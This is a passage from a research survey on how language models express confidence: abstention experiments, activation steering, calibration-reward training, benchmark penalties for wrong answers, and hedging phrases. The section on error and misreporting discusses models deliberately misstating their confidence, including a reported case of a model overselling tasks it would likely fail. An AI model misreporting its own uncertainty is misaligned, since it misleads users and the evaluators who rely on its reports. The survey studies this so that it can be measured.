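This rules out less than Kumaran claims. In the "noisy estimate" account, the model abstains when its stated confidence, which includes the noise, falls below a threshold. Noise that raises an answer's rating makes the answer more likely to pass the threshold, so the noise predicts the decision. If the signal and the noise follow bell curves of equal width and the model abstains half the time, the noise alone has an AUROC of 0.83 for the decision and 0.50 for correctness. Both accounts predict the pattern that Kumaran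 found, so the pattern doesn't distinguish between them.

The shared noise could be a stable mistake, such as overrating every answer that contains a familiar name. A model that made this mistake would rate those answers highly and commit to them. The remainder would then predict its decisions even though the model had only misjudged correctness and had no separate willingness to commit. The noise cannot be random variation between replies, since these models ran without sampling randomness and did not see their ratings when they decided.

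Clustered ratings cause another problem. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time. Subtracting a rising trend from a nearly constant rating leaves a falling trend, so the remainder mostly ranks answers in the reverse order of their token probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.215 for correctness and 0.177 for abstention, close to one minus the token probabilities' own AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.82. The labels vary more, but many of them are tied, so the same effect probably lowers their AUROCs for both correctness and abstention somewhat. Kumaran takes the correctness AUROCs that fall below 0.5 as evidence that the labels hold no extra information about correctness. The ties may explain those figures instead, in which case the labels' AUROC of 0.64 for abstention is also too low.

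A regression that uses all the confidence measures together avoids this problem and supports a narrower version of the claim. The two stated measures typically added only about 2% of what the regression could explain about correctness. For abstention, the stronger of the two typically added 34%. Beyond what token probabilities provide, stated confidence therefore adds little information about correctness but does add information about the model's decisions. It is still unclear whether this extra information reflects a willingness to commit or a mistaken belief about correctness.

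How well stated confidence predicts a model's decisions also depends on the format. Labels predicted decisions best in the two Gemma models, while 0–100 ratings predicted them best in GPT-4o and Qwen. The rank correlation between a model's labels and its ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.51. They should agree more closely than that if both clearly measured a single internal readiness to commit.

### Looking for the decision inside the model

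Kumaran also trained classifiers on Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. A classifier predicting whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for one predicting whether the answer was correct. The two classifiers relied on almost perpendicular directions in the activations.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is partly expected, because the model computes its decision from the same question and answer that produced these activations, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. The more informative result is that Gemma's decision was largely predictable before anyone had asked for it, although the decision classifier scored only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had seen the options.

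To test for a causal link, Kumaran took the direction in Gemma's activations that distinguishes high stated confidence from low, and removed the part it shares with token probabilities. Pushing the activations along the remaining direction towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often across 200 test questions. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of questions without any push. Something connected with stated confidence therefore influences Gemma's decision whether to abstain. The experiment doesn't show that writing down a high rating makes the model answer, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it does.

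An earlier study by Kumaran and others, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, produced a much larger effect. It listed passing as a fifth option beside the four answers. Pushing Gemma 3 27B's activations from low to high confidence cut its rate of passing from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers derived the direction of this push from token probabilities, so the result does not directly concern stated confidence.

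The direction may also represent the pass option as well as confidence, because the researchers found it by comparing questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the pass option with questions on which the two were close. Pushing along it could therefore change whether the model passes without changing its estimate of being right. The accuracy figures also suggest that the direction is only weakly related to correctness. With the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma withheld about two thirds of its answers, but its accuracy on the rest was 59.2%, only 5.5 points higher than the 53.7% it scored when it answered nearly everything.

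The study does provide independent support for the narrower claim about stated confidence. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict passing even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and question difficulty, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Training one format and testing another

If a model has one estimate of how likely it is to be right and has to learn how to express it, practice in one format might help in another. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. The models learned to rate their confidence in a single answer, to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right, or both.

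To create the training targets, the researchers had each model answer every question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. For the ratings, they converted this agreement into a probability, using the accuracy they had observed at each level of agreement. For the comparisons, the target was the question with the higher agreement. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia, and the test questions covered misconceptions, medicine and law. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

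| Test | Questions | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (AUROC) | Misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Rating (AUROC) | Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Rating (AUROC) | Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparison (share correct) | Misconceptions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Comparison (share correct) | Medicine | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
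| Comparison (share correct) | Law | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The comparison score is the share of pairs in which the model had picked the question it got right, counting only pairs where it got exactly one right.

Training on comparisons did not improve the ratings on any of the three sets. It is less clear whether training on ratings improves the comparisons. It significantly improved them on medical questions, but it produced no gain on any set when the researchers scored the comparisons by which question had the more consistent answers.

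Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn two distinct routines rather than two ways of expressing a single underlying signal. The results also fit a weaker reading, in which a model has one internal estimate but has learned to express it only in the format it practised. Either way, an evaluator who finds good ratings after this kind of training cannot assume the model would do well in a format it hasn't practised. Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini the best ratings on all three sets, and improved Llama's ratings but not its comparisons.

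Better discrimination did not always bring better calibration either. Training reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 on new questions from the school mathematics set. On the misconceptions, which it had not trained on, its AUROC improved but its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

Steyvers and colleagues derived their targets from agreement, so their models may well have learned to report consistency. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, used accuracy as the target instead. For each of ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a copy to predict, before answering, the probability the original would assign to the correct option of a multiple-choice question.

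They then compared the predictions with accuracy and with consistency, which they define as how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. Questions like this can show whether a prediction follows accuracy or consistency.

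For arithmetic, the predictions followed accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on medical topics outside its training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. Its predictions also never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often far lower.

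Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, whereas the medical and general test topics were new. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical or general questions, their predictions followed consistency there too. They suggest that a model can learn from experience how well it does on a familiar type of question, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar questions it can rely only on its own beliefs, and it may be unable to tell a firmly held false belief from a true one.

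This is partly unavoidable, because a model that doesn't know the right answer is likely to give an estimate that matches its own probabilities more closely than the truth, just as a calibrated rating predicts the model's decisions better than it predicts correctness. On unfamiliar questions, stating confidence that follows the consistency of its answers may therefore be the best a model can do. This still seriously limits the field's use for identifying confident mistakes.

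The trained predictions came from a small component that turns the model's final activations into a number, not from a written confidence field. Before training, the researchers asked the models to write a number, and these replies had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the trained predictions. Because the format changed along with the training, the improvement doesn't show how much training would improve a written field.

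Stated confidence can carry information that consistency between answers does not, at least on easy trivia. In the small test by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. Combining the two measures brought no reliable gain. The size of the gap between them is uncertain, because three extra answers measure consistency only coarsely and the models made few errors. But agreement could not have flagged the errors that the models repeated every time.

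### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reasoning models usually learn by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for badly judged confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states confidence q, the reward is

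1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

Wu and colleagues reached the same formula by averaging over thresholds.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the reward for being right, the model could avoid any Brier penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score would cause the same problem, because a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would then earn more than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

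The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other sets.

| Confidence measure | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence after ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
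| Answer-token probability after ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier after ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR made the confidence field far more useful with almost no loss of accuracy. After ordinary training the field was useless, even though the same model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Part of the gain on the training task may come from the model learning to lower its confidence whenever a necessary paragraph was missing, because the researchers had removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. This can't explain the whole gain, since the AUROC was almost as high on the other six sets. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, though, the classifier separated right answers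 from wrong ones better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67).

RLCR also has the model discuss its uncertainty before it gives a number. Leaving out this discussion at test time raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.34 that the ordinarily trained model got with the discussion. The reward therefore mattered more than the discussion. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence stated during the model's reasoning.

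These gains show that the field responds to training, but not what the model has learned to report. Damani and colleagues tested the model's consistency by having it answer the same question several times and adding up its confidence in the different answers. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on the training task but exceeded it on other datasets, so the model was still too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

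A good score on one field can therefore have several explanations, and an evaluator needs questions on which they predict different results. Questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer can show whether the field tracks consistency. An unfamiliar format or subject can show whether the model learned its response for a particular kind of test. The evaluator could also ask for the rating under different penalties for error, to see whether it reflects willingness to commit. Higher penalties should make a model less willing to commit to the same answer, but they should not change its estimate of whether that answer is right.

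### Error and misreporting

A model misreports its confidence when it has one estimate and states another. Writing "confident" beside a wrong answer does not by itself show this, since the model's estimate may also have been high. Misreporting is deliberate if the model does it because of the effect the report will have.

A wrong answer marked "confident" is poor evidence that a model is miscalibrated or that it misreports its own uncertainty. A perfectly calibrated model that says "confident" when it is 90% sure is wrong about one time in ten. A model that says "confident" at lower probabilities says it more often and is wrong more often. A model can also be sincerely mistaken, as when it gives the same false answer every time and its own probabilities show no sign of a problem.

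A mismatch between stated confidence and an internal signal is stronger evidence of a problem, but it doesn't establish misreporting either. In the RLCR study, the ordinarily trained model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so the confidence field did not reflect useful information that the model had. But training had never rewarded the model for filling in a confidence field, so lack of practice is enough to explain the mismatch.

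An internal signal is also only indirect evidence of what the model believes. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures which answer a model favours before it states one, by comparing how likely it is to continue with each possible answer. Wording those answers differently gave highly correlated but not identical measurements, and the researchers say they have not found a belief that is independent of wording. Researchers train classifiers on the model's activations for answers already marked right or wrong, so the classifiers may pick up patterns that the model does not use when it writes its confidence.

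To show that a model is misreporting its confidence, an evaluator has to know or supply the model's estimate and change only the reward for a high report. Arghal and colleagues' game supplies the estimate, so poor self-knowledge can't explain why their model oversold tasks it would probably fail. It is less clear that the misreporting was deliberate, because a model with a habit of presenting its services favourably might do the same without considering the fee.

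Kumaran's experiment did not test honesty, and it offered no reward for a high rating. The agreement it found between ratings and decisions does not rule out inflated ratings, even if a model that hides its doubts when rating an answer would act on them later. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a model that added 10 points to each one would have exactly the same decision–truth gap, provided that no rating reached the top of the scale.

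## What published benchmarks record

A few published benchmarks record information about a model's uncertainty. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain short factual questions that the model can decline to answer. AbstentionBench also lets the model decline, and it includes questions that have no answer. Of the four, only Humanity's Last Exam has a multi-level confidence field.

| Benchmark | Format | Scoring | Not measured |
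|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Answer-or-pass | Shares right, wrong and not attempted | What the model would have answered when it declined |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer-or-pass | +1 right, −1 wrong, 0 for declining | The threshold the model used |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0–100 field | Accuracy and calibration error | Discrimination |
| AbstentionBench | Answer-or-pass | Whether the model declines when it should | Whether it can spot its own errors on answerable questions |

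### Accuracy alone rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right and as few wrong as possible. Many scoreboards report only the share of questions a model gets right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this teaches models to guess, because declining to answer never scores better than guessing. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. The paper reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

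OpenAI's post about the paper uses SimpleQA results for two of the company's 2025 models to illustrate the problem. The table also includes a model that always declines to answer, and shows what each model would score if a wrong answer lost 1 or 3 points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at −1 | Score at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
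| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure. The comparison doesn't show that scoreboards caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in other ways too.

SimpleQA's summary measure, the F-score, only partly corrects this. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model got right and the share of its attempts that were right. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 30% and o4-mini 24%. But an extra guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, or 15% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

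### How a penalty changes the ranking

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score at −1 | Score at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 35 | −15 |
| Cautious | 40 | 8 | 52 | 40% | 32 | 16 |

The bold model scores higher on accuracy and with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, but the cautious model scores higher with a penalty of 3. They tie at a penalty of about 1.18 because the bold model has 20 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones (20 ÷ 17 ≈ 1.18).

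The two models might have the same knowledge. Suppose the cautious one declines 37 questions that the bold one answers, and the bold one gets 20 of them right, or 54%. Answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and above 75% if it is 3, so those 37 answers raise the bold model's score under the first rule and lower it under the second. If the instructions had stated the penalty, both models could have adjusted, and they would have tied under either rule.

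*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. Its main reason is that, without a stated confidence threshold, no model can be best under every penalty unless it is always right. The paper's list of examples pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its formula, t/(1 − t), gives a penalty of 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.67, so anyone copying the proposal should use the formula rather than the examples.

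### A penalty the model is not told about

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The instructions ask for just the answer. If the model doesn't know or needs more context, they tell it to be clear about this, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

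A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so the best confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. Because the prompt doesn't include this threshold, a model that declines whenever it is less than 80% sure has followed the instructions as well as one that declines below 50%, but it will usually score lower.

The grading also counts some hedged answers as refusals. In one example given to the grading model, the reply says that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two people, one of whom is the right answer. This reply is graded "not attempted".

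When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the best confidence threshold for answering to one in three.

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the benchmark, has since removed questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had one model leading on accuracy and another on the main score. The shares of wrong answers and the scores at −3 below are calculated from the published figures, as are Gemini's accuracy and Claude's hallucination rate, so they are approximate:

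| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at −1 | Score at −3 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 45 | 11% |

Claude would lead with any penalty below about 0.54, and Gemini with any larger one. For newer models, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this benchmark, but accuracy doesn't measure how often either model declines to answer.

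The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully right, including refusals. A model can therefore lower it by withholding answers it would have got right. If Claude Fable 5.1 declined 10% of the questions, all of which it now answers correctly, its rate would fall from 69% to 52%, but it would give just as many wrong answers. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

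A falling hallucination rate is better evidence when accuracy also rises. When GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that accuracy rose by 8 points and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. The share of wrong answers must therefore have fallen by more than a tenth.

These results now count towards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had recommended a similar change to the main scoreboards, arguing that separate hallucination tests would have little influence.

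Combining accuracy and hallucination rate can lower a model's score when it gets more questions right. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 turned refusals on 1% of the questions into right answers. Its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% to 71%, because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by a smaller total. On these rounded figures, its contribution to the index would fall from 8.36 to 8.35 points. A plain penalty for wrong answers would avoid this.

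### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. In one respect this is more informative than an answer-or-pass test, because it records a confidence level for every answer, including answers to questions the model would have passed on if given the option.

The exam's calibration error is hard to compare across generations of models, since higher accuracy alone can lower it. A model that always stated 90% confidence would have an error of 80 points if it got 10% of answers right and only 19 points if it got 71% right, although its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases.

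Accuracy on these questions has risen that far. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports 71.3% on HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions. But Artificial Analysis grades HLE-Diamond only for correctness, so models get no credit for well-judged confidence or for declining to answer. A separate Artificial Analysis index includes the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions, but replaces the 0–100 confidence field with an option to decline.

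### Questions with no answer

A model may decline to answer because it doesn't know the answer or because the question has none. *I-CALM* separates these cases and groups AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, with work on unanswerable questions. For example, "What year did she win the prize?" has no answer until someone says who "she" is, however much the model knows.

Declining a question with missing details or a false assumption is correct regardless of which facts the model has learned, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what confidence threshold the model should have used. But this mostly tests how well the model reads the question. A model could learn to notice these flaws and still express certainty about every wrong date it gives. The reverse is also possible, so a good result on AbstentionBench doesn't imply a good result on SimpleQA.

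### What developers report

Developers publish system cards alongside major releases to describe a model's testing and safety. The SimpleQA figures above come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which splits replies into right, wrong and declined. Readers can use those three numbers to calculate a score with any penalty for wrong answers.

Statements about hallucination are often of limited use. When Google announced Gemini 4 Neon, it said the model had recorded the company's "lowest fabrication rate yet" in internal testing of its coding tool, but gave no figure. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the model fabricated less because it knew more or because it declined to answer more often. The preparedness assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, but doesn't show how well the model reports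 its uncertainty.

### Objections to stating the penalty

IBM Think reports that Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, said on a podcast that a model that answers every question with "I don't know" isn't very useful either. The proposed rule partly addresses this. A right answer earns a point and declining earns nothing, so declining every time is the best policy only for a model whose confidence never reaches the threshold. On a hard enough benchmark, however, a model that always declines can still outscore most real models, as it would have on AA-Omniscience. Publishing accuracy beside the penalised score would expose such a model.

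Another objection is that any particular penalty is arbitrary. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title, and a benchmark's designers can't know what users will do with an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts this but argues that stating the threshold makes the grading fair, even if the number is arbitrary or random, because every model can adapt to it. The paper also concedes that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out how serious an error is and how much doubt the model expressed.

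Developers could instead try to reward "I don't know" from the start of training. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, warned in the same IBM article that this might damage the model in other ways, since researchers don't fully understand why the current method works so well. Soule expects some hallucinations to remain however models are scored, and wants separate checks on whether evidence supports a model's statements.

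All of this assumes that models will act on a penalty once they have read it.

### Whether models follow the stated payoffs

*I-CALM* mainly tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure subjects. The prompt asks the model for its confidence in each answer, gives some principles about honesty and evidence, and announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, so the model should answer only if p is above 0.7.

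Whenever the model declined to answer, the researchers asked again and required a best guess. These guesses show whether the withheld answers would have been wrong, which SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience don't record.

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% |

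The full prompt cut wrong answers from about 517 to 200 per 1,000 questions, and right answers from about 453 to 364. Accuracy fell from 45% to 36%, while the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer rose from −6 to 16. The same model could rank higher or lower on a scoreboard depending on the prompt.

The model was fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. About 64% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 20% of the guesses it made after declining. But 64% is below the 70% the payoffs require, so it answered too often.

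The plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain affected models very differently. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. AA-Omniscience uses a similar instruction, so some of the differences on its leaderboard may come from how models respond to the wording.

The researchers also tried extreme payoffs with GPT-5 mini, this time without the principles. The share of questions answered is calculated from the other rates they report.

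| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 42% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1% | 75% | 45% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99% | 69% | 43% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 43% | 29% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 made almost no difference to GPT-5 mini. At a penalty of 100, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 99%, 43% of its answers were still wrong. Offering 40 points for "I don't know" made the model decline more often, but it still answered 43% of the questions, even though a right answer earned only 1 point. It seems to have responded to the general suggestion that declining was welcome without calculating when it should decline. Multiplying all three point values by the same factor changed little. This is correct, since the threshold stays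 the same, but a model that ignored the point values would have behaved the same way.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports that GPT-5 mini ignored the penalty in much the same way. Larger and newer models may do better. For GPT-5 mini, letting the evaluator choose which answers to keep worked slightly better than the I-CALM prompt. When the evaluator ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the same number as I-CALM had, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% under I-CALM. The two methods were nearly equal with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (33% wrong with ranking, 32% with I-CALM), and I-CALM did better with Llama 3 8B (57% with ranking, 52% with I-CALM).

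## Confidence expressed in ordinary words

Most people who use a chatbot never see a confidence field. They read sentences, and any doubt the model conveys is in words such as "probably" and "I think". To test this free-form confidence, evaluators first have to turn the words into numbers. There are four main ways to do this, and one phrase can get a different score from each. Suppose a model writes "probably" in 40 answers:

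| What the evaluator measures | Score for "probably" |
|---|---|
| How often the answers with the phrase are right | 0.75 (30 of 40) |
| The model's internal confidence in those answers | 0.90 on average |
| How likely readers think the answers are, going by the wording | 0.70 on average |
| The whole spread of readers' estimates | Mostly between 0.55 and 0.85 |

When researchers score a model's confidence words by its accuracy or internal confidence, "probably" could mean almost anything, provided that the model uses it consistently. Scoring by readers' estimates uses the meaning people give the words, but assumes that the readers surveyed resemble the people who will use the model. Averaging those estimates also assumes that readers roughly agree, so some researchers keep the whole spread.

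### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, scored each confidence phrase by the share of answers containing it that were correct, for seven models on seven sets of questions. One example is GPT-4o's use of "fairly certain" on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. If 20 of 31 answers with that phrase are right, it scores 0.65, and the evaluator then treats the phrase as 65% confidence. With only 31 answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus 17 percentage points.

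On new questions from the same set, these scores had an average ECE of 8.2 points, compared with 16.6 for confidence the models stated as numbers. The comparison favours the phrases, because their scores came from the model's past accuracy on that set, while the numbers were not corrected in this way. A model that wrote "fairly certain" beside every answer would do very well on this test, because the phrase's score would be the model's average accuracy.

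When the researchers applied the scores to other question sets, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 17.7 points. Answers given with a particular phrase were more accurate on sets where the model was more accurate overall (average correlation 0.76). If a calibrated model used "fairly certain" for a fixed range of belief, answers with that phrase would be about equally accurate on easy and hard questions, and the model would use it less often on the hard ones. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also differed greatly between sets (average rank correlation 0.21).

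A model might still use each phrase consistently for the same degree of belief, even if its beliefs are sometimes wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The researchers had each model answer every question repeatedly and defined its internal confidence in a sentence as the share of its other answers that did not contradict that sentence. They scored each phrase by the average internal confidence of the sentences containing it. Averaged over the 13 models, these scores differed from the internal confidence of individual sentences by 0.12 on the dataset used to calculate them and by 0.20 on a different one.

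The order of the phrases looked more stable here. In 11 of the 13 models, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68. But the researchers had counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, and much of the stability came from it:

| Model | Rank correlation with "no hedge" included | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
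| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

In four of these five models, the most reliable information in the wording is whether the model hedged at all. Their prose therefore works much like a yes/no field, although it appears to offer dozens of confidence levels.

A small error can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of any model (0.08 on the same dataset and 0.12 on others), but its internal confidence varied very little from phrase to phrase. When every phrase has nearly the same score, predicting the score is easy, but a reader learns very little from the model's choice of phrase.

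### What readers take a phrase to mean

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the decisiveness of a statement as how likely a reader would think it is to be true, judging only by the response. Asking people to rate every statement is slow, so researchers usually use a second language model as the judge.

Judges differ considerably in how closely their scores match people's ratings. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) inserted hedges into 300 short answers and compared judges' scores with published human ratings of the same hedges. Their own combination of judge and instructions correlated with the human ratings at 0.665, compared with 0.210 for the setup from the 2024 study.

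Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected a larger set of human ratings. Four models wrote answers at five requested levels of confidence, and five people rated each of 10,000 answers from 0 to 100. These are the typical errors of several judges against those ratings (the square root of the mean squared error):

| Judge | Typical error |
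|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with the 2024 study's instructions | 19.6 points |
| GPT-5 with the 2024 study's instructions | 16.7 points |
| GPT-5 with a more direct request | 13.5 points |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 7.1 points |

The small model's lead comes partly from how the researchers cleaned the data. For each requested level of confidence, they discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average, which left 12,762 of 50,000. This removed careless ratings, but it must also have removed some genuine disagreement. The small model learned from ratings filtered the same way, so it would probably match unfiltered ratings less well.

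Tao and colleagues acknowledge that readers can reasonably disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. One person might take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) allow for this by representing each phrase as a probability distribution, fitted to surveys of readers such as radiologists. "Maybe" could be a distribution with a broad peak at 0.5. When they calculate ECE, they split an answer containing "maybe" across all the confidence groups. With five groups of equal width, 30% of the answer would go to the middle group, 25% to each group next to it, and 10% to each of the outer two.

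This measure penalises vagueness as well as overconfidence. Suppose a model writes "maybe" beside every answer and gets half of them right. The average meaning of "maybe" matches the accuracy exactly, but with the 100 narrow groups that Wang and colleagues use, the ECE is about 0.19, because some readers take "maybe" to mean 20% and others 80%, and both are wrong about this model. Penalising vagueness is sensible if the aim is to inform individual readers, but it makes the result hard to compare with an ordinary ECE.

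Wang and colleagues also calculate how often a writer should replace one phrase with another, for instance "likely" with "maybe" 30% of the time. This can improve calibration, but if the writer picks which statements to change at random, it won't help readers tell correct statements from incorrect ones.

Hedges in the same sentence can affect one another, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, fit a distribution of perceived confidence to the whole statement, using language models in place of human readers. Their score penalises a wrong answer more heavily when these readers agree that it sounds confident. One group of wrong answers, with an average perceived confidence of 0.81 and strong agreement, scored 2.93, while another, with an average of 0.66 and little agreement, scored 0.49 (lower is better). They call what the score measures "faithfulness",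 but it compares the wording with whether the answer is correct, not with the model's internal confidence.

### Hedges compared with numbers

With a way to score hedges, an evaluator can compare them with a numerical confidence field. Tao and colleagues did this on SimpleQA, using their small trained model as the judge. They asked each question plainly, then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and then with a request for a number. The table gives the AUROC for a selection of their models:

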